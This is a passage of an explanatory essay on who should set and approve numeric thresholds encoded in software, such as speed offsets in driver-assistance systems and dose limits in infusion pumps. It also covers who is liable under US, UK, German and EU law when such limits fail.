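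A plan lets the manufacturer change the number, but the FDA decides by how much. Others can change a number without a plan. A hospital pharmacy committee that edits its drug library, for example, doesn't need one because it isn't the manufacturer. Plans are mostly between the company and the FDA, and the public usually sees only a summary.

Vehicle regulators could use a similar change plan for thresholds that affect compliance with traffic law. RDW's approval of Tesla's system didn't fix the maximum speed offset. With a change plan, RDW would have had to decide at the start how high the offset could go. Tesla could then have lowered the offset at any time but would have needed approval to raise it above that limit.

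### The case for public approval

The strongest objection to leaving these choices to companies concerns legitimacy and can be put as a short argument:

1. Choosing the number in the software is a way of making law.
2. Making law requires public authority, and people must be able to contest the result.
3. Private encodings of legal limits therefore need public approval.

The American law professor Danielle Citron provided some of the best evidence for the first premise in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Between 2004 and 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the software that Colorado used to decide who received public benefits. One rule denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law. American agencies normally have to announce a rule change and invite comments on it. The Colorado programmers changed the rules in practice, probably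 without realising it, and nobody had a chance to comment.

The Colorado software determined what the state owed other people. A carmaker's threshold mostly controls its own product, so it seems closer to a taxi company's rule that drivers stay 5 km/h below the limit than to a law. Companies routinely interpret the law for their own purposes, and a wrong interpretation doesn't bind anyone else. If a carmaker programs a following distance of 60 metres where the law would accept 50, it is being cautious with its own cars, and other carmakers can still use 50.

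The premise is more convincing when the number determines what other people may do or receive, or when it moves risk onto people who never agreed to it. When an insurer's opioid limit stops a patient's prescription, the patient can't ignore the limit, whatever its legal status. Pedestrians don't choose whether the cars around them have a speed offset, and a manufacturer that installs the same offset in tens of thousands of cars affects far more pedestrians than any single driver does. These choices resemble legislation closely enough for the second premise to matter, even though they aren't literally legislation.

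Diver explains that premise by distinguishing legality from legalism. Under legalism, rules are commands and citizens' only role is to comply, whereas under legality citizens have some part in making the rules, however distant, and can argue about what a rule means in their own case. Hildebrandt's objection to software that applies and enforces a norm in one step rests on the same idea. Diver still thinks some kinds of encoding could strengthen legal protection. Much depends on who uses the encoding and at what stage.

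Democracies let private and professional bodies write many of the details. Building codes refer to technical standards that industry committees draft, and courts look to medical guidelines when they judge a doctor's care. These examples are consistent with the second premise, because a public body usually chose to rely on those documents and can stop. They also show that public authority can come from limited delegation, without a public body approving each detail.

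The conclusion is therefore too strong, since a legislature could let manufacturers choose their own numbers within a range, require them to publish the choices, and have a regulator audit them afterwards. In another respect it is too weak, because approval can provide authority without providing a way to contest the result. RDW is a public body, but a resident of a street with a 30 km/h limit could not challenge Tesla's 50% offset before the cars could use it. Citron's remedies, which address this gap, include records that show which rules a system applied, publication of the code, and a chance for the public to comment before an agency automates a policy.

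### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can cite expertise, speed and local conditions. A car's software contains thousands of numbers, and few legislators could judge whether to assume a braking rate of 6 or 7 m/s² on wet asphalt. Having to approve each number would overwhelm any regulator, and the reviews would probably become a formality.

Delaying a software update can be unsafe. Waymo updated how its cars handle school buses before it filed the formal recall. If it had needed approval first, the cars would have run the old software for longer.

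Local conditions matter most in hospitals. A dose that is dangerous on an ordinary ward may be routine in intensive care. The pharmacists and doctors on a hospital's committee understand its patients better than a national regulator can, and they can also hear from the nurses who use the infusion pumps. For similar reasons, the WHO expects countries to adapt its guidelines before encoding them.

These are good reasons to delegate the technical part of a threshold. Engineers can measure how fast a car stops, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much extra risk a pedestrian should bear to save a passenger a minute. Many numbers involve both kinds of judgement. The reaction time in a safe-distance formula, for example, is partly a fact about the car and partly a decision about how cautious to be.

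The need for speed justifies only some of the freedom companies might want to change thresholds themselves. An urgent repair usually makes a system more cautious, so a regulator could let companies make such changes immediately and require approval for changes that loosen a limit. But the regulator would have to define "cautious" separately for each threshold. Insurers that cut off opioid patients thought a lower maximum dose was cautious, and a car that brakes hard for every doubtful sign can cause a crash behind it.

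Local knowledge is a better argument for letting a hospital committee set the threshold than for letting a carmaker set it. The committee's members work with the people their decisions affect, and a doctor who needs an unusual dose can ask them for it. A carmaker sends the same software to thousands of towns, where the road authority usually has the local knowledge.

Prior public approval is most justified for numbers that let a system exceed a legal limit, as a speed offset does, deny people something they would otherwise receive, or put bystanders at greater risk. For other numbers, a public record of the choice and the reasons for it may be enough. Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, describe how to produce such a record. Their example is the Highway Code's advice to overtake only when there is a "suitable gap" ahead of the other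 vehicle, which programmers have to turn into a distance that depends on speed and weather. They propose that several people with different backgrounds first write down their own interpretations of each vague term and then try to agree on one. If the group can't agree, the system should implement all the interpretations and tell the user that another reading is possible.

When a rule can be read two ways, a benefits calculator can show the user both answers, but a self-driving car behind a cyclist has to either overtake or stay behind. Its manufacturer could still publish the gap it chose and the interpretations it rejected. A cycling group that considered the gap too short could then challenge that specific number and ask the regulator to require a longer one.

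## Who is liable when an encoded limit fails

If the self-driving car hits the cyclist while overtaking, the passing distance its manufacturer chose becomes evidence in court. The judge may be the first public official to consider whether that distance was reasonable. The kind of case determines what the cyclist has to prove and against whom.

| Route | Who acts against whom | What they have to show | Result |
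|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic offence | The state against the driver | A breach of traffic law, whether or not it hurt anyone | Fine, driving ban or, in serious cases, prison |
| Negligence | The injured person against anyone who was careless | Less care than the law required, which caused the harm | Compensation |
| Product defect | The injured person against the manufacturer | An unsafe design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate warnings, which caused the harm | Compensation |
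| Professional malpractice | The patient against a clinician or hospital | Treatment below the level of competent practice, which caused the harm | Compensation |
| Regulatory recall | The regulator against the manufacturer | A safety defect or a breach of a technical standard | A free repair, but no compensation |

One crash can lead to several kinds of legal claim. Negligence concerns how carefully somebody behaved, while product liability concerns the product itself, so in many countries a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable for a defect. The difference is smaller in the United States, where courts in most states decide whether a design was defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer alternative. This is much like deciding whether the engineers were careless.

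### What breaking a limit proves

In most American states, someone who breaks a safety law without an excuse is automatically negligent, a rule called negligence per se. The rule applies only if the law exists to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. A speed limit meets both conditions when a speeding car hits a pedestrian. California only presumes negligence, which the driver can rebut. English courts treat speeding as evidence of carelessness.

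The injured person still has to prove that the breach caused the harm. If the pedestrian stepped out so close to the car that it would have hit them just as hard at the legal speed, the speeding did not cause the harm.

Keeping within a limit does not by itself rule out liability. A driver who passes a school in fog at exactly the 50 km/h limit may still be negligent. For products, the US vehicle safety statute similarly provides that compliance with a federal technical standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

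An exception applies when a lawsuit would undermine a federal regulator's choice. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

### Supervised and driverless cars

When a driving system requires human supervision, the driver is liable for speeding. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the US regulator's investigation of traffic violations by Teslas, describes the driver as "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. Britain and most American states don't require proof of intent for speeding, so a driver who relied on a system that misread a sign is still guilty.

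A car without a driver doesn't fit this system. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer of a driverless car a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must pass to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict a company's fleet or suspend its permit. If the department is willing to use these powers, they will probably deter a large company more than a fine of a few hundred dollars would. Texas took a simpler approach. State law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when Waymo received its citations over school buses there.

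Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for each authorised vehicle before it goes on the road. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who commits no offence through how the car drives while its self-driving feature is on. This immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and where they leave the car parked.

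When a vehicle speeds while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation, but the company isn't liable for the speeding offence itself. Withholding safety information can be a crime. Driving once at 52 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may therefore have no legal consequence unless it is part of a pattern. For injuries, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the vehicle's insurer to compensate victims first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. These rules are untested on the road because Britain hasn't authorised a vehicle yet.

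German law puts most of the cost of accidents on the vehicle's keeper ("Halter"), who is usually the owner. The keeper must compensate people the vehicle injures, even if nobody was careless, and compulsory insurance covers this. The law also presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. For automated driving, Germany kept this structure but raised the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million.

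Since 2021, Germany has also allowed cars without a driver in approved areas. Each needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can shut the car down or approve a manoeuvre remotely. The supervisor isn't legally the driver, so if a driverless car speeds, there may be nobody who committed the driver's offence. The supervisor and keeper can still face penalties for neglecting their own duties, and anyone the car injures can still claim against the keeper.

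### The Benavides verdict

A manufacturer can be responsible for a crash even when the driver is too. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, an older and simpler driver-assistance system than the one Tesla now wants Europe to approve. McGee bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

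McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he admitted fault. In August 2025 a Miami jury still found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay the victims' side $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

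The case involved a limit that Tesla had written down but not encoded. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was for controlled-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have made the software enforce the restriction and should have monitored drivers more closely. Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't tell how much this argument influenced them.

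The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, objects that the verdict imposes a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A general duty to turn every warning in a manual into a hard limit would be excessive, but enforcing a restriction is less of a burden when the manufacturer wrote it and the car's map already distinguishes highways from other roads.

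Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states presumably mean three times Tesla's share, or about $128 million, because three times the total losses would be $387 million, more than the jury awarded. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending. Even if Tesla loses the appeal, other juries will be free to divide the blame differently.

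### Traffic violations as a safety defect

US law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. A traffic violation isn't automatically such a defect, so NHTSA has to connect the violation to a risk. That connection is harder to make when a human driver supervises the system, because the manufacturer can reply that the driver should have prevented the violation.

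In PE25012, its investigation of traffic violations by Teslas, NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible, but is examining whether some of the system's actions are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". At least some of the cars that ran red lights seem to have stopped completely first, and a driver whose car has stopped has little reason to expect it to set off again while the light is still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

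In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which defines the alleged defect as responding to signals, signs or lane markings in ways that may break traffic law, or failing to warn the driver adequately of what the car is about to do. It lists four types of violation: running red lights, driving towards oncoming traffic, using the wrong lane, and violations at railway crossings. By then NHTSA had 80 reports, up from 58. For every crash, it asked Tesla for a timeline beginning 30 seconds before the first violation and for its assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

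Speeding isn't on the list, which isn't exhaustive. But the agency's reasoning doesn't fit a speed offset well, because a driver who chose to go 10% over the limit isn't surprised and has plenty of time to slow down. Still, NHTSA has treated speed as a safety matter before, in the 2023 Tesla recall that covered variable speed zones.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. After several extensions, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of individual crashes. The case was still a preliminary evaluation in September and had not led to a recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026) explains that NHTSA must upgrade a case to an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. A separate investigation of how the same software performs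 in poor visibility reached that stage in March. Tesla could also recall the cars without waiting, as it did over the rolling stop.

The petition about Tesla's robotaxis in school zones raises a simpler question. No driver supervises those cars, so NHTSA can consider whether the speeding itself creates an unreasonable risk. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

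### Doctors, hospitals and the makers of dosing software

Doctors can be liable both for overriding a dose limit and for obeying it. A doctor who exceeds the limit needs a reason that competent colleagues would accept, and should record the reason and monitor the patient. If the patient is harmed, the software's log proves that the doctor saw the warning. If a doctor obeys the limit when a competent doctor would have recognised that the patient needed more, the software's block is a poor defence unless the doctor tried the available ways around it.

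An experiment suggests that jurors may favour doctors who follow an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults short stories about a doctor who received dosing advice from an AI system and then harmed a patient. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no comparable advantage. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so their verdicts could differ. Still, a doctor who worries about lawsuits has some reason to stay at the usual maximum even when the patient needs more.

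Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, though many American doctors are independent contractors. In many states, hospitals also have their own duty to maintain safe equipment and sensible policies. That duty matters for drug libraries because the hospital chose the limits in them. If its pump records show that a hard limit repeatedly blocked doses that doctors needed to give, the hospital will have trouble explaining why nobody reviewed the limit.

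American manufacturers have two relevant defences. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. The doctrine doesn't protect the maker from claims that the design was defective, and it makes little sense when there is no doctor between the software and the patient, as with an AI system that renews prescriptions by itself. The second defence is federal preemption, where federal law overrides some state-law claims. How much it protects a device maker depends on how the product reached the market.

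| Product | FDA route | Effect on state-law claims |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk devices | Full premarket approval | Blocks most claims, except those based on a breach of the FDA's own requirements |
| Most infusion pumps | Clearance as equivalent to an existing device | Most claims can proceed |
| Control-IQ, when the FDA first authorised it | "De Novo" authorisation of a new type of device, with special conditions | Unsettled |
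| Decision-support software that isn't legally a device | None | No preemption under device law |

The first two rows come from the Supreme Court's decisions in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The last row depends on a 2016 statute that exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To be exempt, the software must make recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and let the professional independently review the basis for them. Under guidance the FDA relaxed in January 2026, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

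The exemption spares a company the cost of FDA review, but the company then can't use that review to block a lawsuit. The exemption does help the company argue that the doctor was responsible, since the doctor could check the software's reasoning. A hard limit fits the exemption poorly, because a doctor who disagrees with the software still can't give the dose.

American courts have traditionally reserved product liability for physical goods, and they disagree about whether software sold on its own counts as a product. A patient who can't sue under product liability has to prove that the developer was negligent, which is usually harder without access to the code.

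### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024), like the 1985 directive it replaces, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

| | 1985 directive | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear whether it is a product | A product, including AI systems and software sold separately |
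| Updates | Liability for defects that existed when the product went on sale | Also covers defects introduced by the manufacturer's updates, and failure to supply updates needed for safety |
| Proof | The injured person proves the defect, the harm and the link between them | The same, but courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or a causal link |

The rule on updates matters because a car's thresholds can change after it is sold. Suppose a car leaves the factory with a safe following distance, and an update two years later shortens it too much. Under the old directive, the manufacturer could argue that the defect didn't exist when it sold the car. Under the revised one, that defence fails if the manufacturer still controls the software.

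The changes to the rules of proof may help injured people even more. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of the speed limit the car detected. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

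Approval by an authority isn't a full defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but this defence doesn't cover offering a 10% offset that a regulator allows but doesn't require.

A car already on the road falls under the old rules, but the revised directive treats a product as new after a substantial modification, and a large software update can count as one. Courts will have to decide whether an update in 2027 brings a car sold in 2024 under the revised rules. The directive also doesn't cover claims against people who used a product carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

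### A car doing 55 in a 50 zone

Suppose a driver in a German town uses a supervised system with a 10% offset, and the car travels at 55 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver has committed a regulatory offence and, having chosen the offset, can hardly deny knowing that the car would speed. German police usually subtract 3 km/h for measurement error, which leaves 52 km/h, and the standard penalty is €30, imposed on the driver and not the manufacturer.

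Now suppose a pedestrian steps into the road without looking. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s².

| Distance to the pedestrian | Impact speed for a car at 50 | Impact speed for a car at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 50 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 20 m | 37 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 28 m | No collision | 27 km/h |
| 35 m | No collision | No collision |

At 28 metres, the extra 5 km/h caused the collision. At 20 metres, the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway, but the extra speed made the injuries worse. At 12 metres, the driver would not have started to brake before impact at either speed, so the driver can argue that speeding made only a small difference to the harm.

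The car's keeper is liable in all three collisions, and the keeper's insurer pays. The court may reduce the compensation because the pedestrian was careless too, but probably by less at 28 metres than at 12.

The insurer could then try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. If the revised directive covers the car, the insurer would argue that a car sold with a built-in way to break speed limits isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer would reply that the driver chose the offset, could have braked at any time, and was using a function that an authority had accepted. I expect this reply to succeed more often with a 10% offset than with the earlier 50% one, but no court has decided the point. The European Transport Safety Council says the offset breaks UN rules, which is disputed. If a court agreed with the Council, the insurer could ask the court to presume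 a defect.

The result changes if the driver set no offset and the car did 55 because it had misread the sign. The driver is still liable for speeding if careful attention would have revealed the mistake, but the claim against the manufacturer is much stronger. In a self-driving car authorised under the British Act, the person in the driver's seat would normally be immune. The Act doesn't make clear whether they would still be immune if they had asked the car to speed, though the regulator is unlikely to authorise a car that offers that option.

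### A dose that the pump refused

Suppose a patient in an American intensive-care unit has dangerously low blood pressure. The doctor orders noradrenaline at 1.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the hospital has set the pump's hard limit at 1. The pump blocks the dose, staff take 40 minutes to find someone who can change the limit, and the patient dies.

The doctor judged the dose correctly, so the malpractice claim would concern the delay in giving it. Many pumps have a basic mode that works without the drug library, and the staff could perhaps have used it or called the pharmacy sooner. If a competent doctor would have known about these options, the delay may be negligent. If the hospital forbade the basic mode and never told staff how to get an urgent exception, the hospital is the more natural defendant.

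The claim against the hospital would focus on why it chose 1 microgram and why it provided no quick way to override the limit. A pharmacist could testify that the limit had prevented tenfold overdoses. That would support having a limit, but it wouldn't explain why the hospital set it so close to doses that very sick patients sometimes need. The hospital would be in a much stronger position if it had set a soft limit at 1 microgram and a hard limit well above that.

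The pump's maker has a good factual defense, because the pump enforced the number the hospital had entered. If the maker had built the cap into the pump, its defense would be much weaker. Preemption probably wouldn't help, since most infusion pumps reached the market through clearance. The learned intermediary doctrine wouldn't protect the maker from liability for a bad design.

Causation is likely to be the hardest thing for the family to prove. Suppose experts agree that the patient had a 40% chance of survival with the prompt dose and 25% without it. Under the traditional rule, the family loses, because the patient would probably have died even with the prompt dose. Some states instead compensate for the lost chance. If full compensation would be $2 million, a loss of 15 percentage points would be worth $300,000. English courts have refused to compensate for a lost chance in comparable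 medical cases.

A patient may have even less recourse when an insurer's software applies the cap. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an opioid dose above 90 MME, a patient insured through a private employer can usually sue only for the benefit the plan owed. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that federal law on employee benefits blocks state-law claims for the harm such a refusal causes. One patient's insurer in that case would not initially pay for the painkiller his doctor had prescribed, and he suffered severe internal bleeding after taking a cheaper one.
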